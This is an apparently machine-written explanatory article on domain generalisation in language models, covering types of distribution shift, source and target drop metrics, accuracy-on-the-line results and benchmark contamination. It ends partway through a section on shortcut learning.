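# Domain generalisation in language models: why performance falls on new domains and how to preserve it cheaply

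## What is a domain, and what does it mean to generalise beyond it?

Domain generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to do well on a kind of data it wasn't trained on. Suppose a team trains a sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews as favourable or unfavourable, on several thousand book reviews. The classifier is nearly always right on book reviews held back from training. The team then runs it on airline reviews, which contain complaints that never appeared in the training data, such as lost suitcases. Researchers in domain generalisation study how many more mistakes the classifier makes on the new reviews, and how the team could have reduced that number before seeing any airline reviews.

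Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023) tested this case in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*. Their sentiment data covers appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines, with about 10,000 training reviews for each. They call each of these a domain, a word the field uses loosely. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the literature, states that no precise definition exists, and its examples include fiction, telephone calls, biomedical papers and African-American English.

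Calderon and colleagues adopt a formal definition of a domain as a joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ over inputs $X$ (here, texts) and outputs $Y$ (here, labels). It gives the probability that a random draw from the domain produces a particular text with a particular label. A model learns from a source domain $S$ and is then used on a target domain $T$. If $P_S(X,Y) \neq P_T(X,Y)$, there is a distribution shift. Data from the training distribution are called in-domain, and data from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD).

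This definition is so permissive that last year's book reviews and this year's count as two domains, since they are certain to differ in some way. In practice, researchers divide texts by a named category, such as topic, style, source or language. They also use different names for the problem of generalising to new domains. Štefánik (2022), in *Methods for Estimating and Improving Robustness of Language Models*, found it called "out-of-distribution generalisation", "domain generalisation", "distributional robustness" and plain "generalisation".

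### What can shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the standard types of shift correspond to changes in different factors.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y|X)$ stays the same. For example, "The cabin crew ignored us" appears only in airline reviews, but it would be a complaint in any domain.

In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X|Y)$ stays the same. For example, an ambiguous review such as "Well, that was an experience" is probably praise where nine reviews in ten are favourable, but probably a complaint where most are unfavourable. Bayes' rule gives the change in these probabilities, so a model can correct for the shift once it has the new proportions.

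In concept shift, $P(Y|X)$ changes, so the same words should get a different label. The 2022 review gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is negative about software but positive about mascara. The correct label can also change over time. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) mentions the case of a negative word becoming slang for something good.

The names for types of shift vary between papers. Calderon and colleagues call label shift "prior shift", while the 2022 review uses "label shift" for what most authors call concept shift.

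Natural domains usually differ in several of these ways at once. Calderon and colleagues tried to isolate topic by giving every domain within a task the same number of training examples and by balancing the classes, which removes most of the label shift. Concept shift is harder to remove, though some of it comes from missing context. If the input includes the product category, "mascara: it doesn't run" and "software: it doesn't run" are different inputs, each with a stable label, and the concept shift becomes covariate shift.

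### What a method may see of the target

Modern language models are first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, with no human labels. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller dataset, often labelled examples of one task, and changes its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Full fine-tuning allows every parameter to change. A user can also prompt the model, which leaves its parameters unchanged. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples (a "few-shot" prompt), and the model continues the text.

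A shift can therefore occur between pretraining and fine-tuning data, between fine-tuning and test data, or between pretraining and test data when there is no fine-tuning. The research problems differ in how much access a method has to the target domain beforehand.

| Setting | Target-domain data available | What the method changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain generalisation | None | Parameters, from source data only |
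| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Texts without labels | Parameters |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Some labelled texts | Parameters |
| Few-shot use, source examples | None | The prompt |
| Few-shot use, target examples | A handful of labelled texts | The prompt |

The idea in the first row is old. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) describes domain generalisation as transfer learning without knowledge of the target during training. Few-shot prompting can be either generalisation or adaptation, depending on where the examples come from. Calderon and colleagues put source-domain examples in their prompts, so their few-shot results are about generalisation. If the target domain is airline reviews, pasting four labelled airline reviews into a prompt is a light form of adaptation. The distinction matters when reading results, because a method that needs fifty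 labelled airline reviews may be excellent but can't help a team that has none.

### Why no method can handle every shift

If $P(Y|X)$ can change in any way, two possible airline domains could have the same texts but opposite labels. The book reviews are the same in both cases, so a training method returns the same classifier. If that classifier's accuracy is $a$ in one domain, it is $1-a$ in the other, so no method can guarantee better than 50%. More book reviews don't help, because they carry no information about which airline domain is the real one.

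An obvious fix is to assume covariate shift, which means that no input changes its label between domains. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, showed that this does not guarantee that a classifier trained on the source will work on the target. In their example, points are evenly spaced along a line. The source domain consists of the odd-numbered points, all labelled negative, and the target domain consists of the even-numbered points, all labelled positive. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so none changes its label. The points are so close together that any interval has almost the same probability under each domain. For each domain, some cut-off classifies every point correctly, but the best cut-off for the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

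Text is somewhat like this example. Two reviews are seldom identical word for word, so the claim that identical texts keep their labels is nearly always true but uninformative. The example lacks a single classifier that does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift guarantees nothing if either that joint classifier or the similarity of the unlabelled data is missing. This holds for any algorithm without labelled target examples, even if it has unlabelled target data.

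Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, reach a similar limit from another direction. They ask when a learner can recover a rule everywhere after seeing only part of the input space, as when a model trains on five-digit addition and then meets six-digit numbers. Their "no free lunch" theorem says that for an infinite input space, any set of more than two candidate rules and any training size $M$, some choice of $M$ training inputs defeats every learner on at least one rule. The proof is short:

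- Take three yes-or-no rules. On any input, at least two of them must agree.
- There are infinitely many inputs and only three pairs of rules, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs.
- Build the training set from $M$ of those inputs. The labels are the same under both rules, so the learner gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one.

In this argument, the difficulty comes from how the known inputs relate to the unknown ones, and hardly at all from the size of the model class, which is the usual explanation in learning theory. So a guarantee for longer inputs doesn't carry over to harder theorems or a new topic.

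Having many source domains does not by itself solve the problem either. The motivating case in *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) is a diagnostic tool trained at rich hospitals and used in rural clinics. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu point out that if all the observed populations are identical, a hundred of them provide no more information about a different population than one does. They settle for doing about as well on the new domain as the worst classifier that the source evidence has not ruled out, which is a strong guarantee if the sources are informative but an empty one otherwise.

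They also found that, in the worst case, a small labelled sample from the target doesn't reduce the amount of source data needed. This holds until the target sample reaches the order of $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is about enough to learn without any source data. Here $d$ measures the richness of the set of candidate classifiers, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated excess error and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure.

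These are all worst-case results, and real target domains, such as airline reviews for a book-review classifier, aren't chosen to make the classifier fail. Adaptation works in many applications, as Ben-David and colleagues say. The theorems show that every successful method relies on something staying stable between domains, whether or not its designers say what. Dwork and colleagues list the usual assumptions: that the causes of the label work the same way everywhere, that the target is a mixture of the sources or lies within some measurable distance of them, or that all domains share a compact internal representation. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (2025) adds that the features that determine the label must take values in the target that already appear in the sources. For the review classifier, it is plausible that "disappointing" and "would recommend" keep their meaning from books to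 airlines. But the model may not learn to rely on such words, and may instead learn a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label only in the training domain.

### What counts as unseen after web-scale pretraining

Domain generalisation, by definition, requires a target domain that was absent from training. This can rarely be shown for a model pretrained on much of the web. For example, a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews probably began as a model whose pretraining text included many complaints about airlines, so airline reviews would not be an unseen domain for it.

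In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the overlap between test items and the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. They searched for "semantic duplicates", training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words or supply the idea needed to solve it. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test set from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. Developers' filters for removing test items from training data mostly look for matching strings, and no single filter caught more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The search covered about 260 gigabytes, all of the post-training data but only 1% of the pretraining data, so the true overlap is probably larger. Outsiders can't run this search on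 models whose training data are secret.

This exposure can be mistaken for generalisation. The same researchers fine-tuned models on data that included artificial duplicates of some items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, at a realistic rate of about 4 in 10,000 training items. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points on other MuSR items that had no duplicates in the data. Across their experiments, such gains mostly did not extend to other benchmarks. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports a similar problem for image models. It describes web-scale training sets restricted to a single visual style, and concludes from models trained on them that the old difficulties persist and that web-scale data create only an "illusion" of OOD generalisation.

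There are two ways to keep the term usable. One is to train a model from scratch on text with known limits. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a 25-million-parameter model, letter by letter, on machine-written children's stories that should contain no typing errors, then added typos to a chosen share of the words. Typos really are out-of-distribution for that model, but it is far smaller than anything in commercial use. The other way is to use a weaker standard and call a domain unseen if the fine-tuning data left it out. Calderon and colleagues do this, and they suggest that varied pretraining data, including possible contamination, may explain part of the robustness they observed. Studies of this kind test whether fine-tuning on one domain preserves an ability in another that the model may already have gained from pretraining.

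### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and some proposals for cheap, robust fine-tuning depend on knowing which parts of a transformer do what. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model, there are 32 layers and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it; they only add to it. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) gives the update at layer $l$, for one position in the text, as

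$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r_l$ is the residual stream after the layer, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of attention head $h$, and $m_l$ is the output of the feed-forward layer.

Attention heads move information between positions. In a model that generates text, a head reads the streams at the current and earlier positions, weights them by relevance and adds a blend to the current one, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes. In "the seats were not comfortable", a head working at "comfortable" could add the information that "not" came before it. The feed-forward layer reads only the current position. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the original size. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) calls each number in that longer list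 a neuron, although the word can also mean any single number in a network. An active neuron adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active it is.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the components so far. Researchers can therefore delete one head's contribution, or replace it with an average, and see how the prediction changes, which is called ablation. The change also includes indirect effects, because later layers take the altered stream as input and change their own outputs.

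### What "cheap" means

A remedy for domain shift can reduce the need for labelled examples, trainable parameters, memory, computation during training or computation at each use, and reducing one often doesn't reduce the others. Labelling takes human time, and unlabelled target texts are often much easier to obtain, as Ben-David and Urner note in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. This is a large part of the appeal of unsupervised adaptation.

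Papers on efficient fine-tuning often highlight how few parameters are trained. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and learns a small correction to its weight matrices, often trains less than 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning. This saves memory, because standard training stores several extra numbers for each trainable parameter. It reduces computation much less, because each training example must still pass through the whole frozen model, and the error signal must travel back through most of it.

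Few-shot prompting requires no training, but it is expensive to use because a large model has to process a long prompt for every review. Testing every source domain against every target takes 36 combinations for six domains. Because of commercial model fees and the length of the prompts, Calderon and colleagues cut their few-shot tests to three domains per task and 200 test examples per target. A small fine-tuned model costs more at the start, for labels and training, but very little per review afterwards. Using a large model to label the training data can reduce the labelling cost.

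## How much performance do language models lose on new domains?

The simplest way to measure the loss is to subtract a model's score on the new domain from its score on the old one. If a sentiment classifier trained on book reviews labels 96% of them correctly but only 88% of airline reviews, it has lost eight points. But airline reviews may be harder to classify. If a classifier trained on airline reviews would reach only 89%, then seven of the eight points come from that difficulty, and better generalisation is unlikely to recover them.

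### Source drop and target drop

Calderon and colleagues separate the two effects with three scores:

- $SS$ is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain.
- $TT$ is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain.
- $ST$ is the score of a model trained on the source and tested on the target.

The source drop is $SD = SS - ST$, the target drop is $TD = TT - ST$, and the in-domain difference is $IDD = SS - TT$. Adding and subtracting $TT$ gives the relation between them:

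$$SD = SS - ST = (TT - ST) + (SS - TT) = TD + IDD$$

The target drop estimates how much a model would gain from training on the target domain instead of the source domain. The in-domain difference compares two models, each tested on the domain it was trained on, so it doesn't measure transfer. It usually reflects how much harder one domain is than the other, though noisier labels or a smaller training set in one domain would also change it.

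Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. The source drop is 15 in both cases. Models trained on B and C score 80 and 70 at home, so the target drop is 5 for B and −5 for C. On C, the model from A does better than a model trained on C itself, so it would be odd to call it fragile. Calderon and colleagues extend this example to every pair of domains:

| Trained on | Tested on | SS | TT | ST | IDD | SD | TD |
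| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | 90 | 80 | 75 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| A | C | 90 | 70 | 75 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| B | A | 80 | 90 | 95 | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| B | C | 80 | 70 | 65 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| C | A | 70 | 90 | 80 | −20 | −10 | 10 |
| C | B | 70 | 80 | 75 | −10 | −5 | 5 |

When a model moves from C to A, its score rises from 70 to 80, but a model trained on A would have scored 90. A team that looked only at the rise could easily miss this 10-point shortfall, which Calderon and colleagues call an "unobserved" loss. Averaged over all six moves, SD and TD are both 2.5. The two averages must be equal because each domain is the source as often as it is the target, so the in-domain differences cancel.

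*Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) compares classifiers that separate human from machine writing on two datasets, PAN CLEF and COLING. Classifiers trained on PAN CLEF score over 95% on that dataset and much worse on COLING. Those trained on COLING score about 80% on COLING and between 78% and 83% on PAN CLEF. Their scores are similar on both datasets, but on PAN CLEF they score at least 12 points below the classifiers trained on it, and this gap is their target drop. The paper suggests that COLING may be the harder dataset, which would explain at least part of why changing datasets appears to hurt only the classifiers trained on PAN CLEF.

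Computing TD takes enough labelled target data to train a second model. A team with that much data would hardly need domain generalisation, so TD is mainly a research measure. A team with a few hundred labelled airline reviews for testing can compute only SD, and a team with no labelled reviews can compute neither measure.

### Losses across seven tasks

Calderon and colleagues first posted their study in 2023 and published the final version in November 2024. Their models are several generations old, so the numbers are out of date, but the design is still useful because they trained and tested models on every domain. They covered seven tasks with five or six domains each, 21 models and more than 14,000 domain shifts. The table gives their results for two large fine-tuned models, RoBERTa-L on the first four tasks and T5-L on the other three.

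| Task | Average in-domain | Average cross-domain | Average drop | Worst SD | Worst TD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment analysis | 95.8 | 92.8 | 3.0 | 13.9 | 19.8 |
| Natural language inference | 89.3 | 87.8 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 73.3 | 49.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 32.4 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 0.3 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Question generation | 77.4 | 77.2 | 0.1 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
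| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Title generation | 66.5 | 65.2 | 1.3 | 6.8 | 5.1 |

In natural language inference, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In aspect-based sentiment, it finds each thing a reviewer comments on, such as a laptop's battery, and judges whether the comment is favourable. The first four tasks use F1, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers that it finds. The last three use BERTScore, which measures how similar the model's text is to a reference text. Points on the two scales aren't comparable.

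The average drops range from almost nothing to about 24 points, and how researchers built the domains probably explains some of this range. All six question-answering domains are Wikipedia topics from one dataset, so the passage style and question type hardly change. The aspect-based domains come from several datasets, with only about 2,000 training examples per domain. The words the model has to find also change completely between domains, from "battery" and "keyboard" to "waiter" and "pasta".

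The average drop can be small even when the drop for some pairs of domains is large. In sentiment analysis the average is only 3 points, but for the worst pair, a model trained on the target domain would have scored nearly 20 points higher. A similar gap appears in question answering when the share of unanswerable questions differs between domains. The main data keep that share the same in every domain. When Calderon and colleagues restored the natural shares, which range from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-L's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst target drop rose from 2.5 to 10.6. The average changed little because shifts to domains with fewer unanswerable questions offset shifts to domains with more.

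Larger fine-tuned models scored higher in-domain and across domains, and they generally lost less, most clearly on classification tasks. More training data also raised both scores. It reduced the worst drops on classification tasks but left the average drop unchanged, and it made the drops larger in summarisation and title generation. Calderon and colleagues also tried freezing the vectors that represent individual tokens, so that fine-tuning on one domain couldn't distort them. For a smaller RoBERTa model on sentiment, freezing them raised the cross-domain score by half a point and cut the worst target drop from 19.2 to 13.0. In natural language inference, the average gain was only 0.2 points, and the worst drops became slightly larger.

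Automatic scores may understate the loss in text generation. In *Can Smaller LLMs do better?* (2025), domain experts compared summaries from models adapted to the article's own field with summaries from models adapted to other fields, which comes close to measuring a target drop. They judged the cross-domain summary at least as good in 64% of law cases and 40% of medical cases, but in only 12% of scientific cases and 10% of news cases. The sample was small (25 articles per field), and the fields are further apart than the Reddit topics that Calderon and colleagues used for summarisation. Still, the experts' clear preference for in-domain summaries in most fields is hard to reconcile with the idea that summarisation loses almost nothing.

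### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Calderon and colleagues also tested large models prompted with four solved examples from the source domain. On sentiment, the best fine-tuned model fell from 95.5 in-domain to 91.7 across domains, while GPT-4 fell from 95.2 to 94.7. On aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model fell from 74.4 to 47.2 and GPT-4 from 51.0 to 47.9.

A small drop is not always a reason to choose a model. In aspect-based sentiment, GPT-4 lost only three points, but it started 23 points behind the fine-tuned model, and the two scored almost the same on new domains. In question answering, the fine-tuned model was better everywhere, scoring 83.5 across domains against GPT-4's 71.1. Prompted GPT models beat fine-tuned models on new domains in three of the seven tasks: sentiment, aspect-based sentiment and summarisation.

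For prompted models, changing the source domain replaces only the four examples in the prompt, so the target drop measures how much the model would gain if those examples came from the target domain. The drop can be close to zero even when the model is bad at the task in every domain. Calderon and colleagues suggest that prompted models lose less because a few examples tie a model only weakly to the source domain. Consistent with this, adding more examples usually raised both the in-domain and cross-domain scores but sometimes slightly widened the gap between them.

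Examples from a distant domain can be worse than no examples. In *Enhancing Cross-task Transfer of Large Language Models via Activation Steering* (2025), solved questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, helped models with the harder ARC-Challenge but could hurt them on medical exam questions. French examples generally helped with Spanish, while English examples could hurt with Japanese. When a team has only source-domain examples, comparing them with a prompt that has no examples is therefore as important as measuring the performance drop on the target domain.

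### Why challenge sets overstate the problem

Much of the evidence that language models generalise badly comes from challenge sets, which researchers fill with examples that models are likely to get wrong. Calderon and colleagues include in this category HANS, which exposes reliance on superficial cues in inference, and BOSS, a benchmark of difficult distribution shifts. If a challenge set would be hard even for a model trained on similar examples, IDD is positive and the source drop includes that extra difficulty.

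In the A, B and C example, the three moves to a harder domain have an average source drop of 15 points and an average target drop of 1.7. Over all six moves, both averages are 2.5. A researcher who tested only the harder targets and reported only the source drop would overstate the average loss sixfold.

In the real data, differences in IDD accounted for 83% of the variation in SD for fine-tuned models in natural language inference and 96% in question generation, compared with 6% and 2% for TD. This is partly because SD is the sum of IDD and TD, so when TD is small, SD mostly measures IDD. In sentiment and aspect-based sentiment, the two tasks with the largest losses, IDD accounted for only 34% and 27% of the variation in SD, so a large part of the loss was real.

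Calderon and colleagues also found that a model's cross-domain score depends more on how hard the target domain is than on the model's score in its source domain. In natural language inference, the rank correlation between the cross-domain score ($ST$) and the score of a model trained on the target domain ($TT$) was 0.82 for fine-tuned models. In aspect-based sentiment it was only 0.10, so target difficulty is a poor predictor of cross-domain scores in that task.

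Unlabelled target text can help to partly predict the loss in those tasks. The researchers compared word frequencies between domains using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its rank correlation with the target drop was 0.73 in sentiment analysis, 0.54 in aspect-based sentiment and close to zero in question answering, where there was little loss to predict.

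Challenge sets are still useful because they can reveal a specific fault, and users may well write sentences that trigger it. The study by Calderon and colleagues supports the claim that the typical loss from a change of topic is much smaller than the loss on challenge sets, though they expect larger losses when more than the topic changes.

### Accuracy on the line

Another approach is to test many models on the same pair of test sets and plot each model's out-of-distribution score against its in-domain score. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that for image classifiers these points often lie close to a line, so the in-domain score largely predicts the out-of-distribution score. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a set of tissue images.

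This pattern provides a baseline for judging robustness. If $x_f$ and $y_f$ are the in-domain and out-of-distribution scores of model $f$, and $\beta$ is the trend fitted to ordinary models, then the effective robustness of $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = y_f - \beta(x_f)$$

Suppose that ordinary models scoring 85 in-domain usually score 60 on the new domain. A model that scores 85 in-domain and 66 on the new domain has an effective robustness of 6 points, even though its score still drops by 19. If a method raises both scores along the trend for ordinary models, the resulting model is better but its effective robustness is zero.

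The pattern appears in language models, with exceptions. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models with between 11 million and 175 billion parameters. It used SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the in-domain dataset and 15 other question-answering datasets as new domains. Four of these came from *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) and used passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews.

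Almost every model did worse outside SQuAD, and most fine-tuned models followed the same trend between their scores on SQuAD and on other datasets. Neither architecture nor size had a clear effect on how far a model was from this trend. LoRA and other methods that train few parameters made no noticeable difference, nor did two methods meant to improve robustness. Prompted models, however, scored well above the trend on other datasets. Models fine-tuned on a few examples in a prompt format also scored above it, but for GPT models this advantage shrank as the number of training examples grew from 16 to 1,024.

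The best fine-tuned model scored about the same on new domains as the best prompted model, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. A team that cares only about the new domain would therefore have no reason to prefer the prompted model, even though it has more effective robustness.

The comparison is also flawed because SQuAD is the training domain of a fine-tuned model, while a prompted model has a different and much broader training distribution. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines the same problem in CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. CLIP seemed unusually robust when researchers used one standard in-domain test, but the advantage disappeared when they controlled for performance on several. This result may not carry over exactly to prompted language models, but at least some of their apparent robustness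 could come from using SQuAD as the reference.

Training data seem to matter for pretrained models as well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They used loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct text a higher probability. The losses on two datasets $x$ and $y$ followed a curve of the form

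$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

where $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest losses that models can reach with that pretraining data, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a clearly different curve. Changing the model size had almost no effect on the curve, and even replacing the transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, had little. The models were small, mostly around 400 million parameters for those that the researchers trained themselves, and the tests involved no fine-tuning.

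Language models do follow a line, but its position depends on their training data and how they were adapted to the task. Scores also follow the line less closely when the tests are very different. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between scores on a software-engineering benchmark and a science benchmark across 34 leading models. Predictions of one score from the other have a 95% margin of 16 points either way. Because the benchmarks test different tasks, this result is weak evidence about how scores on a single task vary between domains.

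Where the line holds, a team can use it to estimate target accuracy without labelled target data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes counting how often pairs of models give the same answer on source data and on target data. If the two agreement rates lie on a line across many pairs, the accuracy line tends to have almost the same slope and intercept. The pattern held for many neural networks and datasets, but the paper does not claim that it is universal.

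### Whether one test set can stand in for another

Many studies test generalisation on a single new dataset and treat the result as a general property of the model. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) checked whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one new dataset also does so on others.

They fine-tuned models from two open families, OPT and OLMo2, on one of two inference datasets, SNLI or MNLI. They then tested checkpoints from throughout each run on eight inference datasets, including the training one. Simple correlations between test sets would be misleading, because a checkpoint that has learned the task better will usually improve on all of them. The researchers therefore removed the influence of in-domain performance:

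1. For each new dataset $d$, fit a curve $f_d$ that predicts a checkpoint's score on $d$ from its in-domain score.
2. For each checkpoint $t$, compute the residual $e_{d,t} = s_{d,t} - f_d(s_{\text{in},t})$, where $s_{d,t}$ is the actual score on $d$ and $s_{\text{in},t}$ is the in-domain score.
3. Correlate the residuals for one dataset with those for another.

The result is a partial correlation, which is positive if checkpoints that do better than predicted on one dataset tend to do so on the other too. The residual is close to effective robustness, but calculated for checkpoints from one training run instead of for different models.

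Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. Two datasets could have a strong positive partial correlation under one model and a negative one under another, and larger models weren't more consistent. The accuracy scores already show some of this. These are the largest models of each family, fine-tuned on 128 examples from SNLI, where guessing would give 50%:

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
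| --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT seems to generalise well if tested only on MNLI, but it does no better than guessing on PAWS. It also appears to generalise much better than OLMo2 if the two are compared only on SciTail, but much worse if they are compared only on PAWS.

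This is compatible with accuracy on the line, which describes how scores rise together across models of very different quality. Boglioni and colleagues studied the variation that remains after removing that shared rise. Their results suggest that this variation isn't a single quality of "robustness" that a model has more or less of. Awadalla and colleagues averaged over 15 datasets in their main comparison, which would hide such disagreements between datasets.

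The evidence is limited to one task, training sets of 32 to 128 examples, and models of up to about 30 billion parameters. The researchers used only three training runs per setting and couldn't establish whether the test sets appeared in the models' pretraining data. Once in-domain performance is controlled for, much of the remaining variation may be random fluctuation during training, especially for OPT, whose scores on new datasets swung widely between checkpoints. Such fluctuation would also make the correlations unstable. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on a single test set, because the choice of test set can reverse the ranking of two models.

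### Measurements on current models

The newest studies also find that the effect of changing domain varies with the pair of domains. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) tests whether models revise a conclusion when the support for it is withdrawn. The researchers trained adapters, small trainable additions to a model, on one domain at a time and tested each on four. Gains were larger and more consistent in the training domain. In other domains, the effect depended on the pair of domains and on the model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026), detectors lost 14.5 points when the unseen text domain was SQuAD but gained 1.2 points when it was SciGen, a set of scientific texts.

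For strong models working as agents, the clearest measurements come from programming. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) presents a benchmark of 113 original software tasks with no published solutions. MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks, for example by asking for lowercase file names. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeats the comparison between original and modified tasks on two recent models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the modified tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

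Drops of 13 and 16 points are large for such small changes, but they correspond to source drops. Nobody trained agents on the modified tasks, so we can't calculate target drops for comparison. Some of the loss could come from the modified tasks having harder requirements.

The shift is also narrow, since the agent is still doing software engineering on nearly the same problems. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests a wider shift, from mainstream to esoteric programming languages, but it too stays within coding. No study appears to have tested the strongest current models across a full set of source and target domains, as Calderon and colleagues did with older ones. It is therefore still unclear how much performance these models would lose if they were fine-tuned on one domain and tested on a distant one.

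### When the test is in the training data

All these measurements reflect generalisation only if the model hasn't already seen the test. The near-duplicates of test items in Olmo 3's training data showed that exposure can look like generalisation. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* provides more direct evidence from base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after its answer. They then checked whether it reproduced other test items that weren't in the prompt, counting only complete matches of both the question and the reference answer.

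ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. It also copied a typo from one of the reference solutions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. DeepSeek's average fell by only 1.5 points.

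The corrected score underestimates ability, because a model could have solved some of the leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE's corrected score on HumanEval is less than 4%. However, the method misses items that a model has seen but doesn't recite, and it wouldn't detect paraphrases.

Leaks distort the two drops differently. If the source test has leaked, $SS$ is too high and the source drop overstates the loss, while the target drop is unaffected. If the target test has leaked, $ST$ is too high and the source drop understates the loss. The target drop is less affected, because $TT$ and $ST$ come from the same test items and usually from the same pretrained model, so a leak tends to raise both. The leak can still hide a loss if both scores are close to the maximum.

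Keeping a test private helps, but *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) argues that scores can still be inflated in other ways. For instance, an agent with web access may find answers while taking the test. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) guards against inflated scores by keeping its dataset off the public web until release and comparing models whose training data end at different dates.

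Contamination doesn't explain every high score. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that it had inflated leading models' results on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students.

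## Why does training on one domain fail on another?

A fine-tuned model can fail on a new domain for several reasons. It may have learned a shortcut that works only in the training domain. Fine-tuning may have distorted useful features the model learned in pretraining. Or the model may have memorised patterns specific to its training domains.

Each of these causes can produce the same drop in accuracy, so the size of the drop doesn't show which one is responsible. Researchers can test for a cause by changing the training in a way that should reduce the drop if that cause is responsible.

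| Explanation | Change that should help |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut | Add training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong label |
| Feature distortion | Train the output layer before changing the rest of the model |
| Memorised domain patterns | Train on more domains, or remove details that identify each one |

### Word overlap in place of entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (*Right for the Wrong Reasons*, 2019) looked for shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). They suspected that models answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" and the hypothesis "Tourists helped the lawyer", but the wrong answer for "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

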